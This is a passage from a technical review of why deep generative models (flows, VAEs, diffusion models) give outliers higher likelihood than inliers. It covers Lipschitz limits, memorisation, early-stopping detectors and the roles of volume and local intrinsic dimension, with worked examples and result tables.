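Salmona and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error of a model with a given slope, Lip(g). If half the data lie on each of two sets a distance D apart, the total variation distance between model and data (the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event) is at least Φ(D/(2 Lip(g))) − ½. With D = 6 and a slope of 100, that is 1.2%. They proved a similar bound for KL(p_θ‖p*), the reverse of the KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimises.

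*On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) considers an empty ball instead of a gap between two sets. Suppose the map from noise to data has a Lipschitz constant of at most L₂ and sends the centre of the noise to a point c. The model must then give the ball of radius R around c at least as much mass as the Gaussian noise has within R/L₂ of its centre. If the data have less mass in that ball, the total variation distance between the model and the data is at least the difference.

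This limit weakens quickly as the dimension rises. With R = L₂, the forced mass is 68% in one dimension, 39% in two and 0.017% in ten. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise lies about 55 units from its centre, so the forced mass is negligible unless R is close to 55 times L₂. The bound for two separated sets does not weaken with dimension, because the region between two halves of the noise is a slab that extends across the whole space and contains the same share of the mass in any dimension.

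When the goal is to lower density rather than mass, high dimension makes the steepness limit even easier to satisfy. Doubling the stretch in every direction around an image lowers its density by a factor of 2³⁰⁷². The 2018 Glow model gave images of house numbers a log-likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than held-out CIFAR-10 images. Stretching the space around the house numbers by a further factor of 2^1.075, or about 2.1, in each direction would have removed that difference, if their positions in the noise had stayed the same. The steepness limits that make two clusters hard to separate exactly are very unlikely to have prevented such a small change.

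### What trained models do with separated clusters

Experiments confirm that models can leave bridges between clusters, at least in low dimensions. Salmona and colleagues trained three kinds of generator on 50,000 samples from two equally weighted Gaussians. When the means were 20 standard deviations apart, a VAE produced both clusters but also many samples between them. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to generate samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones, produced few samples between the clusters but missed parts of the data. A diffusion model had neither problem. It applies its network many times, so the overall map can be very steep even if the network is not.

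The VAE's slope increased in proportion to its decoder's depth, but only slowly with longer training. For widely separated clusters, the slope remained far below the value needed for an exact match.

Schönlieb and Iske varied the permitted steepness directly. They trained invertible residual networks, the same general design as ResFlow, with 100 layers and about 865,000 parameters. On a two-dimensional pattern of separated squares, raising the limit on each layer from 0.1 to 0.95 reduced the KL divergence from 0.403 to 0.072. A diffusion model of similar size scored 0.075. On two interlocking crescents, however, the best limit was 0.5, which gave a divergence of 0.003. Raising it to 0.95 increased the divergence to 0.013.

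Even under the strictest limit, 0.1 per layer, the map from noise to data can have a Lipschitz constant of up to (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. Yet the network with that limit joined separate squares together. Either this design cannot reach its theoretical maximum or training did not find maps that steep, so the maximum is a poor guide to effective capacity.

Baruah tested whether noise that already has several peaks would help. The target had three separate clusters in two dimensions, and the model was RealNVP. The Wasserstein distance measures how far mass must move to turn the model's distribution into the true one.

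| Peaks in the noise | KL divergence | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.237 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.079 |

Three peaks gave the best result on both measures, but two peaks gave a worse Wasserstein distance than one, possibly because the model had to split one peak between two clusters. The final training loss was almost identical for all three models, so watching the loss alone would not have revealed the bridges. This is expected, because misplaced mass raises the loss only slightly.

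*Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) found that flow matching, a newer training method, consistently overestimated the likelihood of rare events between separated peaks. The paper recommends mixture density networks, which output the weights, means and covariances of a set of Gaussians and so can shift probability between clusters without connecting them through the region in between. Its argument concerns small scientific data sets with at most about 20 output dimensions.

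In contrast, *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports that a continuous-time flow carried samples from a single Gaussian to eight clusters arranged in a circle. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because samples can look right even when the model leaves a little density between clusters. *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors* (2026) describes an earlier gravitational-wave analysis that needed a hand-picked Gaussian mixture as its noise distribution, and offers flow matching as a more expressive alternative.

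### Mixture priors on images

In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) applied the same remedy to outlier detection. They replaced the usual Gaussian noise distribution, called the prior, with a mixture of well-separated components.

The first experiment used two clusters in two dimensions, with outliers near the midpoint. A small flow with a standard Gaussian prior gave inliers an average log-density of −3.25 and outliers −4.87. With a two-component prior, the outliers' average fell to −40.11. The flow with the Gaussian prior separated the groups poorly, but it still gave inliers the higher log-density on average. In this experiment, the bridge of density between the clusters was therefore not enough to reproduce the reversal, in which outliers receive higher likelihood than inliers.

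The image models were trained on the trousers and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST digits. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of the digits, so higher figures are better for detection.

| Training images | Prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | One Gaussian | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers only | One Gaussian | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| Sneakers only | One Gaussian | 1,578 | 1,595 |
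| Trousers and sneakers | Two components | 2,822 | 2,680 |

The two-component prior made the digits much less likely and correctly ranked them below the clothing. The likelihood of held-out clothing changed little as the components moved apart.

The single-class results are hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation. A model trained only on sneakers has no gap between sneakers and trousers in its data, yet it still gave the digits a far higher likelihood than the mixture-prior model did. Sneakers might form several clusters of their own, but Kamoi and Kobayashi themselves conclude that separating the prior has an effect beyond simplifying the data for each component.

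The new prior may have worked largely as a classifier built into the density model. Training used the class labels to assign every image to a component in advance. Glow's components were at −50 and +50 along one noise coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the model had to learn to separate trousers from sneakers along that coordinate. A digit that landed halfway between the two components would lose 50²/2 = 1,250 nats from that coordinate alone, close to the 1,308 by which Glow's score for the digits rose.

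The mixture prior worked less well on more varied images. For CIFAR-10, Kamoi and Kobayashi used only one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. The prior lowered the likelihood of house numbers under the VAE but had only a limited effect on Glow. *Marginal Flow* (2025) also argues that invertible models have difficulty matching the peaks of the noise to those of the data, even when the noise has several peaks.

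### Whether image outliers lie in the gaps

If a lack of capacity causes the reversal, the outliers should lie between the clusters of training data or close around them. Some observations fit this. Uniform images got the highest likelihoods in the 2018 study. A uniform grey image is close to the average photograph, where a model with one broad peak has its highest density. Lowering an image's contrast also moves it roughly towards the average and usually raises its likelihood.

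Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, found a flat boundary with every Fashion-MNIST image on one side and every MNIST digit on the other. No digit is therefore a weighted average of clothing images, so the digits do not lie between the clothing clusters the way 0 lies between −3 and +3. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a flat boundary misclassified about 18% of the CIFAR-10 images and 15% of the SVHN images. A network with three hidden units, given a 30-number summary of each image, correctly classified 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and 99.1% of the SVHN images.

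Easy separation shows that the outliers are not mixed in with the training images, but it does not rule out the capacity explanation. A density model could still assign high density to a region that a classifier can easily separate from the data. The point 0, for example, is easy to separate from the two clusters.

In the same study, Just and Ghosal tested this more directly using a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which records how every pair of pixels varies together. This is one of the smallest model families in use. It can only cover image clusters with one broad peak, so it should fail badly if covering the gaps between clusters is the problem. It scored an AUROC of 0.865 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, while a flow with 44 million parameters scored 0.5.

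On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the Gaussian scored 1.0, but that result needs more caution. The average gap in log-likelihood was about 204,000 nats, nearly 90 times the size of Glow's gap and in the opposite direction. The flows in the same study also scored 1.0 on this pair, unlike those in most other studies, so different image preparation may be responsible.

Flows can also assign abnormal likelihoods to outliers when the training data has no gaps. De Bruin (2024), in *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, trained simple flows on data from Gaussian distributions with known densities and tested them on nearly 300 others. Some outliers still received abnormal likelihoods, even though the training data had a single peak and the same topology as the noise. A linear map would have been enough to match the noise to the data exactly, so the fault must lie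 in the solution that training found.

Salmona and colleagues call it an open problem whether photographs form separate clusters. They suggest that the success of ordinary generators on celebrity faces may mean that the distribution of those images has no widely separated peaks.

If an inability to empty the gaps between the data were the main cause of the reversal, models that can empty them should not show it. Diffusion models left the gap clear in the two-cluster experiments, yet after training on CIFAR-10 they give house numbers the higher likelihood about as consistently as flows do. PixelCNN shows the same reversal, though it has no continuous map from Gaussian noise to restrict it. ResFlow, which has an explicit cap on steepness, did only slightly worse on this pair than models without one. Kamoi and Kobayashi note earlier work in which existing architectures can give outliers low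 likelihoods when training includes examples of outliers. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect a larger model of the same kind, trained in the same way on inliers alone, to correct the ordering.

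## Models that memorise their training points

A density model with plenty of capacity can memorise its training data, concentrating so much density on individual training points that unseen inliers get almost none. This is the opposite of leaving too much density in the gaps between clusters. In an extreme case, a new photograph of a dog and a picture of a house number would both have a density close to zero, and a detector could separate them only by how close to zero each density is.

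### Measuring memorisation

Researchers usually look for overfitting in the gap between training and held-out likelihood. That gap is an average over a whole data set, so it can stay small when a model has memorised only some of its examples. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, score each training point separately, by comparing its density when it is in the training set with its density when it is left out:

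$$M_i=\log P(x_i\mid D)-\log P(x_i\mid D\setminus\{x_i\})$$

Here D is the training set, and P is the density averaged over many training runs, since each run produces a slightly different model. A score of 10 means including the point in training multiplies its own density by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Retraining for every point would take too much computation, so they split the data into ten parts, trained with one part left out at a time, and repeated this ten times.

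They applied the score to VAEs. On MNIST, a learning rate of 10⁻³ produced a visible gap between training and held-out loss, and a rate of 10⁻⁴ did not. Even at the lower rate, one image scored about 80. Its log-density was about −178 when the model was trained without it and −97 when the model was trained with it. The second value is about average for images of the same digit. If that image had arrived as a test input, a detector would have flagged it as a far outlier, although it was an inlier.

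On CelebA, they called the 5% of images with the highest scores "highly memorised". More than half of these had ordinary log-densities, within the middle 90% of all images. Low-density images were more likely to be highly memorised, but many highly memorised images did not look unusual. At the higher learning rate on MNIST, the top scores were already large before any gap between training and held-out loss appeared, so stopping training when the gap appears would not fully prevent this local memorisation.

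The score also distinguishes memorisation from concentration on a surface, which raises the density at every point on the surface, whether or not the point was in the training data.

### Bumps of different widths

The simplest model that can memorise is a kernel density estimate. It places a small bump, here a Gaussian of width h, on each of the n training points and averages them:

$$p_h(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathcal N(x;\,x_i,\,h^2)$$

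The width of the bumps alone determines whether the estimate generalises or memorises. The table uses 100 training points from the two clusters at −3 and +3. It compares the density at a training point near a cluster centre, at an unseen inlier 0.01 away from its nearest training point, and at the outlier at 0. The densities for wide bumps are averages over possible training sets, while those for narrow bumps are for a training set whose nearest point to the outlier is 2.2 away.

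| Width | Training point | Unseen inlier | Outlier at 0 | Memorisation score of the training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 40 | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰ | about 10^(−105,000,000) | about 5,000 |

The wide bumps blur the clusters a little but separate the outlier from the inliers easily. With the narrow bumps, the unseen inlier's density contains the factor exp(−0.01²/(2 × 0.0001²)) = exp(−5,000). The outlier's exponent is about −242 million. (The last column assumes that the training point's own nearest neighbour is also 0.01 away.)

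The narrow bumps give the training points an average log-density of 3.7 nats, compared with −0.91 under the true distribution, so the worse model has the higher training likelihood. The problem is visible on held-out points, where the bumps give an average log-density thousands of nats below zero.

### Whether unseen points really tie

A memorising model gives unseen points tiny but non-zero densities that can still be used to rank them. The smallest positive number in double precision, the usual format for decimal numbers in software, is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, or e⁻⁷⁴⁴. Both densities in the second row are far smaller, so a computer that calculates them directly rounds them to zero and loses the ranking.

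The conclusion holds exactly for bumps of finite extent, such as a bump that is flat within 0.0001 of its centre and zero beyond, as long as no new point lands inside one. Every unseen point then has a density of zero, so all of them tie and the AUROC is 0.5. In this example, about 1% of new inliers would land inside a bump, which raises the AUROC to 0.505.

Gaussian bumps never reach zero, and software can work with the logarithm throughout. Let d(x) be the distance from x to its nearest training point. The nearest bump contributes at least 1/n of the total that all n bumps would contribute if they were equally near, so

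$$-\frac{d(x)^2}{2h^2}-\log n\;\le\;\log p_h(x)+\log\!\big(h\sqrt{2\pi}\big)\;\le\;-\frac{d(x)^2}{2h^2}.$$

If two points' squared distances to their nearest training examples differ by more than 2h² log n, the point with the smaller distance has the higher log-density. With h = 0.0001 and n = 100, that margin is about 10⁻⁷, so the memorising model ranks unseen points almost exactly by their distance to the nearest training example. In the two-cluster example, hardly any inlier is as far from the training data as the outlier, so the AUROC is essentially 1.

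The detector works only if its threshold is set using held-out inliers. If an engineer instead sets the threshold so that 5% of the training points fall below it, it will be near a log-density of 3.7, and the detector will reject nearly every new inlier.

Van den Burg and Williams suggest limiting memorisation by adding a component with broad support and low density. Atypical points would then get a low density whether or not they were in the training set. In a model that has already memorised its training points, however, this component would determine the ranking of most unseen points, and a broad Gaussian centred at 0 would rank the outlier first.

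### When nearest-neighbour distance is a good guide

Distance to the nearest training point works well when inliers lie close together and outliers lie far from all of them, but less well when clusters differ in spread. Suppose one cluster has a standard deviation of 0.01 and another is so loose that its rarer members lie 0.2 from their nearest training points. An outlier 0.1 from the tight cluster is ten standard deviations away, yet the memorising model assigns it a higher likelihood than those rare inliers.

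More data brings inliers closer together, but how much closer depends on the intrinsic dimension. On a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of points. Doubling the number of points on a line halves this distance. If CIFAR-10 has 26 dimensions, as estimated, halving the distance would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as many images. New photographs will therefore always be fairly far from the training photographs, and the ranking depends on whether outliers are even further away.

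In pixel space, inliers may not be closer to the training images than outliers are. Van den Burg and Williams point out that shifting a training image by a few pixels is enough to make a nearest-neighbour test fail. Consider an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 1. Moving the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, while replacing the image with uniform grey changes every value by only 0.5, so the grey image is half as far from the original as the shifted copy is. A model that memorised photographs by placing a Gaussian bump on each one could therefore rank a plain outlier above a detailed inlier, and narrowing the bumps would not help.

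### Likelihood without limit

As the bandwidth h shrinks, the log-density at each training point grows like log(1/h), so the training likelihood of a kernel density estimate has no maximum. A Gaussian mixture with adjustable widths has the same defect, even with only a few components. For example, we can add a third component to the correct two-component mixture for the toy data, with weight 0.01 and centred on one of the 100 training points. The total log-likelihood of the other 99 points falls by about 1 nat, because the original components have slightly less weight. If the chosen point is near a cluster centre, the new component makes up for that loss once its width is below about 0.0035. Each further halving of the width adds another 0.69 nats, with no limit.

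Maximum likelihood therefore has no best solution for such a mixture, so people usually impose a minimum width or penalise narrow components. The spike does little harm to detection, because unseen inliers keep 99% of their density and the outlier at 0 still has a density of about 10⁻²². Unlimited training likelihood makes a detector fail only if the spikes hold most of the probability mass.

In 3,072 dimensions, halving the width of a density bump around a single image raises the log-density at that image by 3,072 × 0.693, or about 2,129 nats. Halving the thickness of a density layer around a 26-dimensional surface raises the log-density by about 2,111 nats for every image on the surface. Concentrating on individual training images therefore adds only about 18 nats per halving, and the model has to learn the position of each image to gain them.

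### What the diffusion loss rewards

Diffusion models usually train on a different objective. The network sees a training image with added noise and has to predict the noise, and the loss is the squared error. The noise is random, so the loss cannot fall to zero, but it does have a definite minimum. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, give the distribution that corresponds to this minimum when there are n training images:

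$$p_t(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathcal N\!\big(x;\,e^{-t}x_i,\,(1-e^{-2t})I\big)$$

The variable t measures how much noise has been added. The formula again describes a kernel density estimate, with one bump per training image and a width that shrinks to zero as t does. Generation ends at t close to zero, so a network that reached the minimum would produce copies of its training images. Only a training set whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions would avoid this.

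A classifier can fit its training labels perfectly and still do well on new inputs, but a diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly produces nothing new, as Marion and Wu (2026) stress in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. The diffusion models in everyday use do produce new images, so their training must stop short of the minimum training loss.

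### When diffusion models memorise

Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long networks take to memorise their training images. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 × 32 pixels, and counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters produced good samples after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces it trained on, and began producing copies after about 300 steps per training face. On these figures, a model trained on 10,000 faces generates good faces without copying from 100,000 to about 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330 training faces, there is no such period.

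They also varied the network from 1 million to 16 million parameters. Doubling its width halved both the time it took to reach good samples and the time before it began to copy training images. Above some number of training images, which depends on the network, it cannot represent the memorised solution and does not copy however long it trains. With fewer images, only stopping training before copying begins prevents memorisation.

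Marion and Wu found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 to 16,384 images and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. Adding images or parameters improved the best samples, but more images delayed memorisation while more parameters hastened it. A simple ratio of capacity to data therefore cannot explain both memorisation and sample quality. The held-out loss revealed the shift to memorisation, but FID did not, because its scores against training images and held-out images stayed almost identical throughout.

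*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) confirms that the number of steps before memorisation is proportional to the number of training examples, and supports the rule with a calculation for a simpler kind of model. It also reports that batch size, the number of examples used in each step, makes no difference. Marion and Wu found instead that, for batch sizes between 16 and 128, larger batches led to memorisation in proportionally fewer steps, so the timing depends on the number of passes through the data. When Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, larger sets still took longer to memorise, although each image had been used equally often. Marion and Wu's rule about passes may hold only for small batches.

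If the amount of training is fixed, larger models should continue to memorise at larger data set sizes than smaller models do. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports this for CIFAR-10 and for photographs of churches. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) measures the effect for simulated maps of the universe. When the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 maps, the share of generated maps that were new rose from 34% to 100% for a smaller network, but only from 17% to 84% for a larger one. Part of the change comes from fixing the amount of training, since a model with fewer training maps is trained on each one more often.

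A model can also retain training images that it no longer generates, so inspecting its samples can miss memorisation. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) trained five identical models on between 100 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. At 2,000 images, checks on generated samples no longer found copying, but the training images were still attractors, meaning that denoising pulled nearby images towards them. The models trained on 10,000 images or more showed no such retention, and a public diffusion model behaved like them.

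Given these results, memorisation is unlikely to cause the reversal in diffusion models trained on all of CIFAR-10, because they show little sign of memorising a data set of that size under ordinary training.

### Which examples models memorise first

So far the training data have contained only inliers, but a company looking for fraud in its records has a training set that already includes some unlabelled fraud. A fully memorised model can't separate these outliers from the inliers. With bumps of width 0.0001, a training outlier at 0 gets a density of about 40, the same as every other training point. With bumps of width 0.3, the outlier's density is only 0.013, because its own bump is the only one nearby, while inliers near a cluster centre get about 0.47. A detector can therefore find training outliers if it scores them before the model has memorised them.

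This requires the model to learn inliers first. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) reports this order in diffusion models trained on 20,000 artificial strings. The strings were built by rules that combine short pieces into longer ones, and some rules were much more common than others. The models memorised strings made of common pieces first, even when no string occurred twice, and data with more rare strings took longer to memorise. Models trained on images showed the same preference. The opposite order was plausible because rare examples cause most of the remaining loss once a model fits most of its data, so the model might have memorised them first.

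That result does not contradict van den Burg and Williams, who found high memorisation scores more often among images of low density. Their score measures how much a point's density depends on its own presence in the training set, not how soon the model starts to copy it. Rare strings also follow the rules of the data, so they are unusual inliers. True outliers might behave differently.

### Stopping before the outliers are memorised

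In *ODIM*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied true outliers. They trained a small VAE on Cardio, a set of 1,831 medical records, 9.6% of which are outliers. The losses of inliers and outliers separated after 10 to 40 training updates, but overlapped again after 500. Kim and colleagues call the early separation the inlier-memorisation effect.

The explanation is that inliers outnumber outliers, so the quickest way to lower the average loss is to fit the inliers. Kim and colleagues proved part of this for a linear VAE with random starting parameters. They showed that the average squared size of an example's gradient (its push on the parameters) grows as the fourth power of the example's norm (its distance from zero). If inliers and outliers have similar norms, each example pushes about equally hard, and the inliers have more total effect because there are more of them. But outliers with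 three times the norm would each push roughly nine times as hard, which would nearly cancel the inliers' advantage in numbers on Cardio.

Feature scaling therefore matters. Centring each feature on its average tends to give inliers small norms and outliers large ones. Rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 avoids much of this imbalance. On 30 tabular data sets, rescaling gave an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.760 for centring.

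The method, ODIM, must select a stopping point for training without labels that identify the outliers. Every ten updates, it fits two Gaussians to the losses of the training examples and measures how far apart they are. It keeps the model with the greatest separation and stops after ten checks without improvement. The final score is the average loss over ten such models, each a VAE variant with a tighter bound on the likelihood. On 46 tabular data sets, the average AUROC was 0.757, against 0.740 for a one-class support vector machine and 0.712 for a diffusion model. On six image data sets, it was 0.813, against 0.757 for the best of the methods selected for comparison. The image inputs were features from a pretrained recognition network rather than pixels.

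The effect also appeared when Kim and colleagues trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST, but Glow detected outliers less well than the VAE variant.

In *ALTBI*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the effect is clearer when the training data contain fewer outliers, and designed a method that removes likely outliers during training. The method starts with ten ordinary updates on batches of 128 examples. It then increases the batch size by 3% at each update and ignores the 8% of each batch with the highest loss. An example's score is its average loss over updates 61 to 80 of a single model, so there is no need to find the best moment to stop.

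They proved that the share of outliers among the kept examples falls towards zero for as long as the inlier-memorisation effect lasts. But the proof uses the average loss of the inliers as the cutoff, which nobody knows in practice. The fixed cutoff of 8% cannot bring that share close to zero when outliers are common. If 35% of the data are outliers, as in some of the test sets, discarding the 8% with the highest loss still leaves a set that is at least 29% outliers.

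Cho and colleagues compared the methods on 57 data sets. The table gives average AUROC and average area under the precision–recall curve, which puts more weight on whether the highest-scoring examples are outliers.

| Method | AUROC | Precision–recall |
|---|---|---|
| ALTBI with a VAE variant | 0.762 | 0.348 |
| ALTBI with Glow | 0.753 | 0.336 |
| ODIM | 0.748 | 0.368 |
| One Gaussian, fitted to the most compact part of the data | 0.748 | 0.337 |
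| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.728 | 0.308 |
| Diffusion model | 0.700 | 0.301 |

ALTBI leads on AUROC and ODIM on precision–recall, so neither is clearly better. The single Gaussian does as well as ODIM on AUROC, although it has far less capacity. It resists outliers differently, by basing its fit on a compact subset of the data.

Averages also hide large differences between data sets. On http, a collection of web-traffic records, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.051 and ODIM scored 0.995. The 2,211 outliers in http probably lie close to one another, so each has a near neighbour that is also an outlier. On features of SVHN images, nearest-neighbour distance scored higher than ODIM, at 0.604 against 0.553.

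Early stopping helps in these experiments because the training set contains outliers, which compete with the inliers for each update. This competition is absent when the training set contains only inliers, which may be why early stopping did not help in the 2018 experiments with Glow.

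## High density with almost no probability mass

A density model can fit held-out data almost perfectly, generate only convincing samples, and still assign higher density to outliers than to inliers. It is enough for the outliers to occupy a very small volume, because even a tiny amount of probability mass then gives them a high density. In the two-cluster example, misplacing 1% of the mass did no harm because the gap between the clusters was wide. In a small enough region, the same 1% would give outliers a higher density than inliers.

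### Counting states

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) illustrates this with a finite number of states. Suppose there are a million equally probable inlier states and 10,000 outlier states that never occur. A model takes 1% of the probability mass from the inliers and spreads it evenly over the outliers.

| | Each inlier state | Each outlier state | Average log-likelihood of inliers |
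|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | −13.8155 |
| Model | 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | −13.8255 |

The model assigns every outlier a likelihood about 1% higher than every inlier's, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. But 99% of the model's samples are still inliers, and the average log-likelihood is only 0.01 nats lower.

With N_in inlier states and N_out outlier states, the order flips once the misplaced mass ε satisfies

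$$\varepsilon>\frac{N_{\text{out}}}{N_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{out}}}.$$

Giving outlier states high density takes less probability mass when there are fewer of them. With only 100 outlier states, about 0.01% of the mass is enough, and the average log-likelihood falls by 0.0001 nats.

### The same count in 3,072 dimensions

For continuous data, volume takes the place of the number of states. Suppose the inliers evenly fill a box in the 3,072-dimensional space of small colour images, and the outliers fill a separate box that is 10% narrower along each axis. The ratio of their volumes is

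$$0.9^{3072}\approx 2.7\times10^{-141}.$$

If the model puts that fraction of its mass in the outlier box, the two densities are equal, and any more mass there gives the outliers the higher density. The inliers' average log-likelihood falls by about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ nats. No held-out test could detect this loss, since double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁴¹ to 1. Sampling would not reveal the outliers either, because we would expect fewer than one in 10¹⁴⁰ generated images.

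The same arithmetic can produce a gap as large as the one in the 2018 experiments, where Glow gave house numbers about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of CIFAR-10 images. If the house numbers filled a box 47% as wide along each axis as the CIFAR-10 box, they would need only a millionth of the probability mass to produce that gap.

Unlike boxes, real image distributions have unknown volumes. But Zhang and colleagues think plain images plausibly occupy less volume, because many more combinations of pixels make a textured pattern than a smooth one. The extreme case is a solid-colour image, where the first pixel determines all the others. About 17 million of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images at this size are solid colours.

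Volume also explains why the reversal occurs in only one direction. If the outlier box were 10% wider along each axis, its volume would be about 10¹²⁷ times that of the inlier box. No model could match the inliers' density throughout that box, because the total mass would far exceed 1. This fits the finding that models trained on house numbers do not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher likelihoods than house numbers.

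Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, had already proposed that high-density regions can have tiny volumes. They trained a GAN on CIFAR images and calculated the density of each generated image from how much the generator stretched the noise around it. They then trained a second network to predict the log-density of any image. This network predicted far higher densities for MNIST digits than for CIFAR images, although the GAN seldom generates anything like a digit. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from flows, because the second network was trained only on generated images and had to extrapolate to digits.

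### Sheets and threads

Kamkari and colleagues link small volume to low dimension. Their example is a three-dimensional model made of two Gaussians that are far apart. The inlier Gaussian is like a sheet, with a large standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny one, s, in the third. The outlier Gaussian is like a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and s in the other two. Let the thread have a weight of 0.001, with σ = 1 and s = 0.0001. The densities at the two centres are

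$$p_{\text{in}}=\frac{0.999}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma^2 s}\approx 634,\qquad p_{\text{out}}=\frac{0.001}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma s^2}\approx 6{,}349.$$

The density is ten times higher at the outlier, though only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. When the thread weight δ is small, the outlier has the higher density if s is less than about σδ.

The local intrinsic dimension (LID) at a point is the number of directions in which the model's density extends widely around it. It is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread. If we define the volume around a point as mass divided by density, then in this example

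$$\text{volume}\;\propto\; s^3\left(\frac{\sigma}{s}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}}.$$

Each missing dimension therefore divides the volume by σ/s, which is 10,000 here. Kamkari and colleagues also derive a relation for general models, in which the mass within a small distance R of a point grows roughly as R^LID. So a point with high density and low LID can have very little mass around it.

A difference in dimension is probably not enough to explain the size of the 2018 gap. The nearest-neighbour estimates were 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 19 for SVHN. Even with σ/s at 10,000, a difference of seven dimensions gives a factor of only 10²⁸. A difference of 70 dimensions would give 10²⁸⁰, still far short of 10⁹⁹⁴. The density around house numbers must also be narrower in many of the remaining directions, as in the two-box example.

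### Reading the dimension from a trained model

Nearest-neighbour methods cannot measure the LID that a model gives to an outlier, because they need samples near the outlier and the model generates none there. Kamkari and colleagues instead calculate the LID from the model itself. For a flow, they take the matrix of derivatives of the noise-to-image map at the outlier. Its singular values are the factors by which the map stretches noise along perpendicular directions. A thin direction has a singular value close to zero, so the LID is the number of singular values above a cutoff τ.

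For a diffusion model, they adapted the method of Stanczuk and colleagues, which subtracts the number of off-surface directions from the total number of directions. They found the off-surface directions from slightly noisy copies of the image, using more copies than the image has dimensions, and again used a cutoff to count the independent ones.

No single cutoff worked well for every data set, so they chose τ from the training data. They used local principal component analysis to count the directions in which neighbouring training images vary, then adjusted τ until the model's average LID on 80 training images agreed with that count. For a flow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC of the detection rule described below from 0.730, with τ fixed at 10⁻¹⁰, to 0.936. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, it lowered the AUROC from 0.961 to 0.951.

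They checked the estimates on artificial data with 800 features and a true dimension between 50 and 200. For both kinds of model, the estimates settled at the true dimension over a range of cutoffs.

### The two-threshold rule

The detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its LID are high:

$$\log p_\theta(x)\ge\psi_{\mathcal L}\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{LID}_\theta(x)\ge\psi_{\mathrm{LID}}.$$

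The method flags points with low density, as usual, but also flags points with high density and low dimension, where there may be little probability mass. The table compares its AUROC with that of the likelihood alone. EMNIST extends MNIST with handwritten letters, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training data / outliers | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
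|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| EMNIST / MNIST | 0.540 | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | 0.485 | 0.491 | 0.452 | 0.458 |

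When the model is trained on CIFAR-10, the rule detects house numbers well, and it does not hurt detection when the two data sets are swapped. It is weak on faces and no better than chance on Tiny ImageNet. These results are expected if those images are about as complex as CIFAR-10, because the second threshold only catches outliers of unusually low dimension.

The scores also overstate how well the method would work in practice. With two thresholds, many settings can give the same rate of false alarms, and Kamkari and colleagues calculate the AUROC from the best ones, which they can identify only by using the test outliers. Either threshold can be switched off, so the score should be at least as high as that of the better measure alone. They tested LID alone on four pairs of data sets with both kinds of model, and in all eight cases the two-threshold score equaled the better single score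 to three decimal places. For the flow, LID alone scores 0.936 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but 0.014 with the data sets swapped. An engineer who does not know what outliers to expect would have to use both thresholds at once and accept false alarms from each.

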